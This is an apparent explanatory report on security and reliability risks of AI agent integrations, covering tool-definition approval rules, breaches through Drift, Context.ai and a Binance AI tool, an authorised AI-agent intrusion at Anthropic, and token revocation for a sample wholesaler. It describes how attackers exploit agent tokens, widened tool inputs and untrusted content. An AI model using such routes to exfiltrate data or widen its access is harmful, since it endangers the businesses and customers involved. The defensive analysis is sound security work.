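If people have to approve every change to an integration, even a corrected typo, they will soon approve everything. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes requiring new approval only when a tool's inputs allow something they didn't allow before.

Let S be the set of inputs a tool accepted at approval and S′ the set it accepts now. The update is compatible if S ⊆ S′, meaning that every old call still works. For each field a, let πₐ(S) be the values the field could take, with "absent" counted as a value. The update widens the agent's authority if, for some field, πₐ(S′) contains a value that πₐ(S) did not. Before the calendar update, "guests" could only be absent. Now it can be any list of addresses, so the update is compatible and also widens authority. (The check treats fields separately, so when the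 old definition makes one field depend on another, the rule requires approval by default.)

A similar change occurred in version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer. The update let the agent choose which command interpreter to use. Old calls still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter might not work for another.

Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 server packages published over 21 months. Of 580 compatible changes to a tool's inputs, 412 widened what the tool accepts. Many of these were minor, but the researchers judged that at least 76 affected an input that controls something consequential, such as where data goes or how a command runs. Those changes were concentrated in a few packages. The table shows how many repeat approvals each rule would have required for existing tools.

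| When the client must approve again | Repeat approvals | Covers the calendar update? | What gets through without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Yes | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| The inputs change | 1,197 | Yes | The above, and rewritten descriptions |
| The inputs widen (SchemaCaps) | 645 | Yes | The above, and inputs that only narrow |
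| Old calls stop working | 617 | No | Changed behaviour, rewritten descriptions and all 412 compatible widenings |

SchemaCaps requires only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but the two rules cover different changes. The compatibility rule requires approval when an update breaks something, which people would probably notice anyway. SchemaCaps avoids approvals mainly by ignoring descriptions, which accounted for 807 of the 2,004. This is a significant drawback because Liu and colleagues found that rewritten descriptions were among the changes that hurt agents most. A client could hold back tools with wider inputs and add description changes to a list that someone reads weekly.

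Every rule also requires approval for newly added tools, and there were 907 of these. With these included, and approvals spread evenly over the packages and months, twelve integrations would need about 23 approvals a month under SchemaCaps and about 43 under hashing of whole definitions. These numbers are rough because the sample consists of official and heavily downloaded servers, with at most 20 releases of each, and because one update can change dozens of tools that an administrator would review together. Nobody has tested how many of the requests people would consider worthwhile.

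The rule is also easy to get wrong. On artificial examples, an earlier version accepted 27 of 330 widening changes without approval. The corrected version accepted none.

Most current software does not require a new approval when a tool's inputs widen. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products, including host applications, developer kits and a scanner. They tested four of them with a server that widened a file-reading tool during a session and added a web address to which it could send data. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine required a new approval. The code editor VS Code ties approvals to the tool's name, so they remain valid after the tool changes. Vercel's AI kit can report that a definition has changed, but only if the developer turns this on. The scanner, mcp-scan, compared descriptions and ignored inputs. The documentation for Claude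 Desktop and Cursor didn't settle the question, and the survey did not include ChatGPT.

When the wholesaler learns about the "guests" field, it can't go back to the old calendar server, because the supplier hosts the server. But it can put a filter between the host application and the server to reject any call that includes the field. Ameur and colleagues built a prototype filter for servers on the user's own computer, and it added about half a millisecond per call. The agent never needed the "guests" field to book a delivery slot, so the wholesaler loses nothing it was using, and the number of routes returns to 60.

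## What have breaches and outages through integrations done to operations?

In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from hundreds of organisations through a sales chat agent that the organisations had connected to their systems. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began at the maker of an AI office product used by a Vercel employee. Six months later, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of Binance's AI tools in the process.

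All three breaches involved an AI product with access to other systems, but this doesn't show that having many integrations caused the harm. One way to test this is to imagine that each victim had only the connection the attackers used, and ask whether the attackers would still have got in and how much less they could have taken.

### One chat agent and 700 organisations

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries. Businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google's investigators found that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers then ran a program that exported data from one organisation's Salesforce account after another, starting no later than 8 August and continuing until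 at least 18 August.

Google counted more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", which could also be true because 700 is a small share of its customers. The reports from that August don't explain how the attackers first got into Salesloft.

The attackers could use the tokens to query support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). They searched this data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. A password pasted into a support case could therefore give them access to a system not connected to Drift. Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, had not seen anyone use the stolen passwords by late August.

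Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August, eleven days after the earliest known theft. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active token for the connection, and Google says the attacks then stopped. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Much of the work for affected organisations came afterwards. Google told them to treat their Salesforce data as compromised, search it for passwords and keys, and replace any they found. Neither report estimates how long this took or how much other work it delayed.

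Salesloft initially said that the incident affected only clients who had connected Drift to Salesforce. It later advised clients who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys to replace those keys. A client who acted only on the first statement would have left those keys unchanged.

Each of these organisations could lose its data through one integration. A client with only Drift and Salesforce was as exposed as a client with twelve integrations, at least until the attackers found a password for another system. The theft was so large because one supplier held tokens for hundreds of clients and a single stolen token led to all of them. The AI model was incidental, because the attackers called Salesforce directly with the tokens and could have done the same with tokens stored by any other program. Custom code was not to blame either, since Drift was a ready-made product.

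### An office product that one employee connected

Context.ai, which makes AI analytics tools, also offered an office product that anyone could sign up for. A Vercel employee connected this product to a work Google account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from the two companies' statements.

In about February 2026, Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and tokens, infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. In March, the attackers entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud account and copied its users' OAuth tokens, including the Vercel employee's. That token gave them access to the Vercel employee's email, documents and calendar. From there they got into Vercel's internal systems, but as of 21 April Vercel had not disclosed how.

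Inside, the attackers could read the environment variables that weren't marked "sensitive" in the projects they reached. Environment variables are settings that Vercel's customers store with their projects, and they often include passwords for databases and payment services. Customers could restrict access to a variable by marking it "sensitive", but the setting was off by default. Vercel said a limited subset of customers was affected.

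Context.ai stopped the intrusion into its cloud account in March, but nobody discovered the theft of the tokens until Vercel investigated. The intruders still had access after being shut out, because a copied token works from anywhere. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. One of its customers said that OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked key on 10 April, and that the key had existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, which doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach nine days before disclosing it. Early accounts of a breach can also be badly wrong. Trend Micro first reported that the attackers had been inside for 22 months, then corrected this to about two months.

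Trend Micro reports no interruption to Vercel's hosting, but customers had to work out which of their credentials were exposed and replace them. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform. The number it had to replace was probably lower, because many variables hold ordinary settings and the attackers reached only some projects.

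As with Drift, the attackers needed only one connection to get in, and the product was ready-made. But the harm spread further. A business could lose its database password because an employee at its hosting company had connected a product the business had never heard of, a risk it could not have found by counting its own integrations. The number of connections mattered more once credentials were exposed, because each credential could lead to another system.

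### Binance's internal AI tool

On 3 November 2026, Binance published a preliminary account of the theft it suffered. The table follows Muncaster's (2026) report of that account, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

| Date | What the attackers did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets | A malicious search ad for Homebrew, a program that installs software |
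| September | Contacted engineer B about a job, and later had B download a coding assignment that contained malware | A fake employer, and a work computer that could run outside code |
| 20 October | Got into the computers of engineers A and C, and found a deployment token on A's | Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool |
| 29 October | Started a malicious program on Binance's systems and moved funds out | The deployment token and engineer C's computer |

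Binance had noticed the first infection in June, replaced the computer and reset the credentials. But by then the attackers knew what engineer A did and who A's colleagues were. Binance apparently missed the movements of 20 October. Nine days later, 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left five of its wallets in four minutes.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal said "none of it required a model." Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but Segal's main advice, to run unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine, doesn't depend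 on it.

I think Segal is right about the other steps, but the role of the AI tool is harder to judge. The published accounts don't explain what the tool could access, what the attackers asked it to do, or whether it was an agent with integrations. Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests that too many people or computers could use it for too much. The tool clearly helped the attackers, but they might have found another way to engineer A's computer without it, as they had in June.

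The deployment token is more likely to have been necessary, since it let them start a program that could reach the service that signs Binance's transactions. The problem was that one token gave too much access, and nothing in the record connects this to the number of integrations Binance had.

*Binance Fully Lifts Withdrawal Suspension Four Weeks After Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the theft also led Binance to halt withdrawals on several networks immediately. Bitcoin withdrawals resumed on 1 November, and customers took out billions within hours. The last restrictions ended on 26 November. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, less than half of what the attackers took.

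### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup only months old, used AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral did this under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in under 12 hours.

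Anthropic confirms the access but says it covered a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems. It says the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights (the trained values that make up a model). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company says it shut off the access the same day.

The two companies also disagree about the effort involved. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to the business software. Both accounts could be right if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours when it switched. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of overstating the national-security implications and not disclosing all its tests, while Cathedral says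 it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral's report was still a draft when these accounts appeared, and both companies have a stake in how the finding is seen, since a security startup benefits if it seems dramatic and Anthropic benefits if it seems minor.

If Anthropic's version is accurate, its suppliers' software was easier to break into than its own. Using more such products gives an attacker more places to try. But neither company has named the products or the flaws, or said that the products were connected to each other or to an AI agent. The case is therefore evidence about the risk of relying on suppliers, not about whether integrations made the intrusion worse. Neither company reports any interruption to Anthropic's work beyond the access it shut off.

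### Outages without an attacker

Connections can also fail without an attack. OpenAI's status page describes an incident in which the write actions of some ChatGPT workspace connectors switched off automatically. Such a fault would leave the wholesaler's agent able to look up order 4417 but not change it. Because lookups would still work, staff might mistake the fault for a decision by the model or a change in their own permissions.

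OpenAI told administrators they could switch the write actions back on by hand while it worked on a fix. This is quick for an administrator who knows which actions were on before. Without a record, the administrator has to guess, and may enable actions that their company had deliberately left off.

A wider fault affected Anthropic's products on 22 October 2025. Anthropic's *Elevated errors using Claude.ai connectors, API server tools, and API MCP Connectors* (2025) lists the first notice at 20:25 UTC, the fix at 22:28 and the end of the incident at 22:45. The errors therefore lasted at least two hours and 20 minutes. "Elevated errors" means that some calls failed, not necessarily all of them. If every call had failed, the incident would have used up more than three months of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows.

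The fault was on Anthropic's side, so, like a failed login service, it could have affected all twelve of the wholesaler's integrations at once while every supplier's status page showed normal service. The number of integrations determined how much work depended on the part that failed, but it didn't cause the outage, since a client with one connector would have seen the same errors.

Neither notice gives a cause or the number of clients who lost work, so these incidents can't show how much harm an outage does. The best-documented stoppages in these cases came from responses to attacks. Drift's clients lost their Salesforce connection because Salesloft and Salesforce cut it, and Binance's customers couldn't withdraw money because Binance had suspended withdrawals.

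### Why cancelling a token interrupts business

A service usually can't distinguish someone using a stolen token from the agent it was issued to, so revoking the token cuts off both. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, clients whose data had not been stolen also lost the connection. An administrator at each client then had to sign in and authorise it again.

In routine maintenance, an administrator can avoid this gap by creating a new token, switching the agent to it, and then cancelling the old one. If the old token has been stolen, that order leaves the thief with access until the last step. A thief who also controls the computer where the agent stores its tokens gets the new one too. Cancelling the stolen token first is safer, even though it interrupts the agent's work.

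How quickly a client should cancel a token depends on what the token allows. The attackers at Binance moved most of a large sum in XRP too quickly for anyone to meet and discuss it, so a client can't wait until it is certain of an attack before it cancels access to payments. If the token only reads delivery slots, the client can spend an hour investigating odd activity first. The wholesaler can treat the two cases differently only if payments and the calendar use separate tokens.

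### Knowing which tokens exist

A client can cancel only the tokens it has a record of. The MCP servers hold half of the wholesaler's 24 credentials, which they use to access the systems behind them. If the wholesaler cancels its own token for the accounts server, its agent loses access to the accounts. But a thief who broke into that server can still use the server's credential to get into the accounting system, and perhaps only the server's operator can cancel that credential.

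The Vercel case shows that a company can also be exposed through connections it never bought. An employee who signs up for a product with a work account can create a token that doesn't appear in any contract or purchasing list. Google lets administrators see which outside applications have access to their employees' accounts, so the wholesaler can find these tokens if someone looks. Trend Micro recommends treating each such application as a supplier and reviewing it before approval and periodically afterward.

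For each credential, a useful inventory records:

- which system it opens and what it allows there;
- where it is stored, including any copies;
- who can cancel it, and how to reach them at night;
- which tasks stop when it goes.

The third item would have saved Drift's clients time. Salesloft handled the OAuth connections itself, but told clients that used their own API keys to replace those keys. Each client therefore needed to know which kind of connection it had before it could tell whether it had keys to replace.

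### Revoking them in order

The attack on Binance shows why cancelling credentials may not be enough. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the unauthorised transfers continued until 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after they began, even though Binance had acted to suspend withdrawals. The attackers had used Binance's signing service to create new authorisations through EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program. These authorisations moved funds outside the normal withdrawal system, so the suspension delayed customers more than it did the attackers. No single key could cancel the authorisations, so Binance had to work out a special procedure, and it finished revoking one wallet's delegation at 00:10.

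A thief with the wholesaler's tokens could leave similar things behind, such as a rule that forwards every incoming email, a new user account in the order system, or a refund scheduled for next week. All of these would survive the cancellation of the token that created them. Suppose the thief has taken the tokens from the computer that runs the host application. A reasonable order is:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the computer, but don't erase it. Save the logs from each connected service as well. The attackers in the Salesforce thefts deleted records of their queries, and Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace plans keep the relevant logs for only six months.
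2. Cancel the refresh tokens together with the access tokens, or the thief can get new ones. Start with payments and email, which can move money and data out. Some services accept an access token until it expires even after its cancellation, so the supplier may also have to block the account.
3. Look for anything the thief created, such as forwarding rules, accounts and scheduled payments, and remove it.
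4. Replace any password or key stored in the emails, tickets and files that the thief could read. This is the step that Google urged on Drift's clients, and it can be the longest, because nobody keeps a list of passwords that people have pasted into messages.
5. Reconnect the integrations one at a time from a clean computer, beginning with those that only read.

The first two steps can overlap, and for the payments token, the wholesaler should cancel before saving anything. More integrations make every step longer. The fourth step lengthens fastest, because a password found in one system may open another that also contains passwords.

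### Running without the agent

The interruption does less harm if staff can do the urgent work themselves. They need their own logins to the underlying systems, since an account shared with the agent would stop working along with the agent's token. They also need to remember how to do the work, and a clerk who has spent a year asking an agent to change orders may no longer know which screen in the order system to use.

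| Access the wholesaler cancels | What stops | What staff can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Refunds | A manager issues urgent ones on the payment company's website |
| Email | Reading orders and sending replies | Clerks work from the mailbox |
| Order system | Creating and changing orders | Clerks enter orders by hand |
| Carrier tracking | Delivery checks | Clerks look up late parcels and leave the rest |
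| Web search | Product and address lookups | Clerks search for themselves |

Staff can process only a limited number of orders by hand. Suppose a wholesaler's agent handles 240 orders a day, and a clerk needs five minutes for each, or 20 hours in total. If two clerks can spare six hours each, they can process 144 orders, and the other 96 wait. After five days the backlog is 480 orders, or two full days of business. Over four weeks, the length of Binance's restrictions, it would reach almost 2,000 orders at five working days a week. A wholesaler that knows this in advance can decide which customers come first, or arrange for temporary staff who already have logins.

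The wholesaler can often restore part of the agent's access sooner. With read-only access to orders and stock, the agent can still prepare each order for a clerk to enter, which might cut the clerk's time per order from five minutes to two. The 240 orders would then take eight hours of work in total, and the two clerks could keep up. This is safe only if the thief didn't use any of the connections that the wholesaler has switched back on.

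The wholesaler can test its plan by cancelling one token on a quiet morning. The test shows who can restore the connection, how long that takes, and whether the inventory lists every task that stops. Carrier tracking is a better place to start than payments.

When the agent restarts, it will find several days of emails in the mailbox, including orders that clerks have already entered. It may enter those orders again, and a few hundred customers could receive their drinks twice. Before the wholesaler reconnects email, someone has to mark the finished orders or tell the agent to begin with messages that arrived after a certain time.

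## Would fewer or more standard integrations reduce the risk?

The evidence suggests that what an agent can reach and do matters more than how many connections it has. One connection was enough to expose Drift's clients and Vercel, so having few integrations doesn't make a business safe, though it could make it safer. Engineers have argued for half a century that complexity causes insecurity and failure. If they are right, a client should keep its integrations to a minimum, but that conclusion is broader than the evidence supports.

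### Three versions of the complexity argument

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommend keeping the design of software that controls access as small and simple as possible, a principle they call economy of mechanism. An unintended way into a system causes no trouble in normal use, so people have to find it by reading the design line by line, which is practical only if the design is small. Evidence that reviewers find such flaws just as reliably in large designs would count against this argument.

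Lin (2022) claims more broadly that every added function brings complexity, which reduces security, and that people's demand for functions is unlimited. Lin's remedy is a disciplined way to refuse some of them, but Lin says no such method exists yet.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow's definitions of the two terms. Interactive complexity means components can affect each other outside the normal sequence of work, whether or not anyone intended it. Tight coupling means there is no slack between two parts, so a problem in one directly affects the other. The system that shipped the wholesaler's order twice had both properties. Unclear replies from two integrations combined to prompt a second release, which went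 straight to the warehouse. A ten-minute hold before packing would have given a clerk time to cancel the duplicate.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the record doesn't fit Perrow's theory, which predicts more accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems than in simpler ones with similar hazards. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates, although Perrow put manufacturing at the safer end. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that the classification might be circular, because a system's accident record may have influenced how he classified it.

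Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity makes design errors harder to find, but they object to treating it as a fixed property of an industry, since engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Such slack usually makes a system somewhat less efficient.

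*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, makes a similar argument about maintenance. Glue code, the supporting code that moves data into and out of a general-purpose package, ties a system to that package's quirks and makes alternatives harder to try. They suggest that a mature system might be 95% glue code and 5% machine learning, though these figures are an illustration, not a measurement. The claim would be wrong if systems with a lot of glue code turned out to be as easy to change as those with little.

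Sculley and colleagues suggest that a developer can either replace a general-purpose package with a clean, purpose-built solution or wrap several packages in a common interface. For an agent, the first roughly corresponds to writing one narrow function and the second to adopting a standard connector, so the paper supports either choice.

### Does complex code have more vulnerabilities?

Several studies of large programs have tested whether complexity is associated with security problems. Shin and Williams (2008) compared nine measures of complexity with security problems in Mozilla's JavaScript engine. The strongest correlation was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

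Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked at Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. They compared features of each component with the number of vulnerabilities in it:

| Feature of the component | Correlation with its vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| How often developers edited it | 0.292 |
| Lines of code | 0.281 |
| Total complexity | 0.276 |
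| Direct dependencies on other components | 0.168 |
| Other components that depend on it directly | 0.156 |

These effects are small. Complexity accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rankings (0.276² ≈ 0.076), and the number of direct dependencies, the closest equivalent to a count of integrations, accounts for only about 3%. Lines of code accounted for as much of the variation as complexity did, so the study can't separate complexity from size. The registry census's link between drift and severe findings has the same problem.

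Zimmermann and colleagues then tried to predict which components were vulnerable. A model that used all the counts and measures found about 20% of the vulnerable components. A model that used only which components each one depended on found 40%, and about 60% of those it flagged were vulnerable. The researchers suggest that dependencies indicate what a component does, such as connecting to the internet. They used a different statistical method for each model, which may explain part of the gain. But the result suggests that a list of the wholesaler's integrations would be a better guide to its risk than their number, twelve.

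In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues studied the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. They required a useful model to find more than 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the others.

| Information the model used | Firefox: vulnerable files found | Firefox: other files wrongly flagged | Linux: trials that met the standard |
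|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 76–86% | 22–34% | 0 of 100 |
| Code changes, developer activity, or all three kinds | 68–88% | 17–26% | More than half |

The complexity model came close on Linux. With a lower threshold for flagging a file, it found 77% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged 29% of the others. But it tended to flag long files, so reviewing those files would have reduced the amount of reading by at most 7% compared with choosing files at random. For every model, fewer than 5% of the flagged files had a known vulnerability, because vulnerabilities were so rare.

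Laurie Williams, who worked on all three studies, still listed complexity as a useful predictor in later slides (Williams, 2020). That is consistent with the results, because even a weak relationship can help reviewers decide where to look first. But a weak relationship is poor grounds for a fixed limit on the number of integrations, especially as these studies examined code within one product, not connections between companies.

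### Number, authority, coupling and upkeep

A new integration usually changes several things at once. It adds a connection, gives the agent authority to read or do more, makes one system depend on another, and creates something to maintain. Experiments described earlier can separate some of these effects:

| What changes | Closest available test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Hao and Tan restricted where an agent could send messages, without removing an integration | Messages to the attacker fell from five in five runs to none |
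| Coupling | MCPHunt compared different paths between systems, using the same model | Planted credentials spread in 0% to 74.4% of runs, though the tasks also differed |
| Upkeep | Liu and colleagues updated servers and repeated the same tasks | GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10 |
| Number | Only the availability calculation, which assumes otherwise identical services | Needing twelve services instead of one raises monthly downtime from 0.7 to 8.6 hours |

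The evidence is strongest for authority, although that experiment had only five runs in each condition. None of these studies isolates the number of integrations. An experiment could do so by giving an agent the three integrations its tasks require, then adding nine it doesn't need. In one version the nine would be read-only, and in the other they could send data or money. If the read-only integrations caused as many wrong actions as the others, the number itself would be a serious problem.

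### Four ways to change a connection

To reduce risk, a client can remove an integration, replace custom code with a standard connector, write one narrow function, or send every call through a gateway. A gateway is a program between the agent and its integrations that can check, record and block calls.

| Choice | Exposure | Ease of diagnosis | Cost | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the integration | Ends its routes, if someone also cancels the token | One less place to look | Staff do the work by hand | All of it |
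| Use a standard connector | Depends on its tools and scopes, which may be wider than before | Known faults and common logs, but other people's code | Cheap to set up; someone must review updates | Any special rules in the custom code |
| Write one narrow function | Limits the agent to one action; the token may allow more | Short code with fixed inputs | A programmer must write and maintain it | Everything outside that action |
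| Add a gateway | Can restrict every integration, but may hold all the tokens | One record of every call | Software, rules and someone to run it | Little, until it fails or blocks a valid call |

Removing an integration that does little is the safest choice. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing a machine-learning model with one input left out at a time, to find inputs it doesn't need. The wholesaler could do the same by replaying a month of recorded tasks with one integration switched off. If the results are just as good, it can cancel that integration's token, unless the integration is needed for a rare job such as the annual stocktake. Unused parts can do damage if they are left in place. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code still in its system.

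### Replacing a GitHub server with one function

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) document an example of the narrow function in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows*. They built a system that turns news articles into podcasts. Its last step opened a pull request, a proposal to add files to a shared code project, through GitHub's MCP server.

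The agent often chose the wrong tool, filled in the inputs inconsistently, or failed in ways the team couldn't reproduce. According to one logged error, the branch (a separate working copy of the project) didn't exist. The team added instructions for recovering from such errors, but the agent remained unreliable.

They then wrote a single function that takes the project, branch, file name and content, creates the branch if necessary, and opens the pull request. At first the agent called this function. Later they had ordinary code call it instead, because opening a pull request with known inputs requires no judgement. They report that this made the system more stable and reduced token use.

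*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) recommends the same approach for security, because using ordinary code for predictable tasks leaves fewer model calls for an attacker to influence. In the wholesaler's case, a program could send the daily stock report without an agent.

The podcast example is weak evidence against MCP, though. Bandara and colleagues give no failure rates before or after the change, and their evaluation covers the scripts and video instructions but not the pull requests. They also changed several things at once, cutting the agent's tools from many to one and moving branch creation, which had caused at least one of the logged errors, into the new function. An MCP server with a single tool that did the same might have worked equally well. The team also continued to use MCP, publishing their finished workflow through their own MCP server.

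The function still requires a GitHub token with the "repo" scope, which allows much more than opening pull requests. The agent can no longer misuse that token, but someone who stole it would have as much access as before. A narrow function therefore also needs a token with narrow permissions, where the supplier offers one.

### What a standard connector shares

Standard integrations can reduce risk because clients share the benefit when someone finds a fault. If a researcher reports a flaw in a widely used browser server, its maintainers can fix it once for everybody. A flaw in the wholesaler's own order integration might remain for years because nobody else reads the code. A common protocol also lets one program check many servers, and common field names let a developer search their logs together. These benefits depend on somebody reading the code and on clients installing the fixes.

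A standard can also require review. According to Li and colleagues' study of Agent Skills, OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before publishing it, and each plugin could perform only the operations it had declared. Few developers or users adopted plugins, partly because writing one took programming skill. MCP dropped the mandatory review. Agent Skills, introduced in 2025, are packages of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads when needed. Anyone who can write instructions can make one, and the major community marketplaces don't require a security review either.

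Attackers soon used this openness. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, and another in July whose skills stole keys and cloud credentials and were installed more than 1.7 million times. They also cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. These figures show how far one attack can spread through a shared marketplace, but not whether marketplace skills are safer than private custom integrations, because there is no comparable scan of the latter.

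Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because a flaw there affects everyone. The theft through Drift reached hundreds of organisations because they all relied on the same service. A standard protocol carries less of this risk than a shared service, since two companies can implement the same protocol with separate code and tokens.

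Standard connections are also easy to add, which encourages clients to add more of them, and a standard connector can give an agent more authority than the custom code it replaces. Suppose the wholesaler's custom code can only change quantities on unpacked orders. Replacing it with a connector that has nine tools, the average for public servers, would make maintenance easier but widen the agent's authority. The wholesaler should then switch off the tools it doesn't need and ask the supplier for a token with narrower permissions.

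### What a gateway centralises

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended complete mediation, which means checking every access against the rules. A gateway is a practical way to do this for an agent with twelve integrations. It could remove the calendar's "guests" field, refuse emails to unapproved addresses, and give every call the same trace identifier. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator can stop all its calls in one place. None of this works for calls that bypass the gateway, so the agent must not hold separate tokens for the systems behind it.

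The gateway then holds those tokens instead, so anyone who breaks into it can use them all. It is also another component that can fail. If each component is available 99.9% of the time, adding a gateway to a task that uses three integrations raises the task's monthly downtime from 2.2 to 2.9 hours. A gateway failure, like the failure of a shared login service, also stops all twelve integrations at once.

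A second gateway could take over when the first one fails. If the two failed independently, both would be down at once for less than three seconds a month (720 hours × 0.001²). But two copies with the same faulty rule would block the same valid orders. Leveson and colleagues describe this weakness in the space shuttle Challenger, where the failure of one O-ring seal caused its backup to fail. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather. Perrow argues more generally that safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, as when tests of a new safety system contributed to the Chernobyl disaster.

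Splitting access between programs may be safer than using one gateway that can do everything. A wholesaler, for example, could route most of its agent's calls through a shared gateway but keep the payments token in a separate program that accepts only an order number and a refund amount. An attacker who took over the gateway could still request refunds, but only to the card used for the order, and the payments program could reject any above a daily limit. The wholesaler would have to maintain two programs instead of one, which is probably worthwhile for payments but excessive for a calendar.

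A gateway suits a client with many integrations and someone to maintain it. A business with two read-only connectors would gain little from one because it can check both by hand. If nobody maintains the gateway, it becomes another unpatched server holding valuable credentials.

### When staff connect their own tools

A strict policy can increase the risk. If the wholesaler refuses to connect the agent to its file store, a clerk may upload the price lists to a personal AI account, where the wholesaler can't see the data, limit the permissions or cancel the token. An approved integration with narrow access would be safer.

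The breach at Vercel came through a product that one employee connected, but published reports don't show that the employee asked for an approved alternative and was refused. The objection is plausible, but it is based on incentives rather than a measured effect. The wholesaler could gather some evidence by comparing the outside applications connected to staff accounts before and after it refuses a request.

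It should also find out what the requester was trying to do. A clerk who wants the file store connected may need only the current price list, which a program could copy to the agent each morning.

### Deciding whether to keep web search

Lin says that organisations have only "messy, undisciplined ways to say no" to new functions. The following rule is one way to make the decision more orderly:

1. Name the task that needs the integration and the person who will maintain it. If there is no such task or person, refuse.
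2. Design the narrowest version that does most of the task.
3. For each version, count the new routes for stealing data and identify the worst single action the agent could take.
4. Choose a wider version only if its extra benefit is greater than its extra expected loss.
5. Set a date to switch it off for a test, and remove it if nobody needs it.

The fourth step compares a wide version w with a narrow version n:

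(V_w − C_w) − (V_n − C_n) > Δp × H

V is the monthly value of the work each version saves, and C is its monthly cost. Δp is how much choosing the wider version raises the monthly chance of a serious incident, and H is the cost of that incident. Nobody can measure Δp accurately for one business, but the wholesaler can calculate how small it would have to be for the wider version to be worthwhile.

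The wholesaler's agent uses web search to look up products and addresses. Unrestricted search can expose the agent to untrusted content and let data leak out. A narrower version would have two functions. One would take a product number from the wholesaler's catalogue and return only the bottle size, strength and barcode. The other would send a delivery address to a single address-checking company and return only "valid" or "not valid".

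| Version | Entry points × stores × outlets | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Any search terms, full text of the results | 4 × 5 × 3 | 60 |
| Any search terms, fixed fields returned | 3 × 5 × 3 | 45 |
| Fixed search terms, full text of the results | 4 × 5 × 2 | 40 |
| The two narrow functions | 3 × 5 × 2 | 30 |
| No search | 3 × 5 × 2 | 30 |

The narrow version leaves no more routes than removing search altogether would. The address company receives customers' addresses, so the wholesaler still has to trust it, but an attacker can't choose a different recipient.

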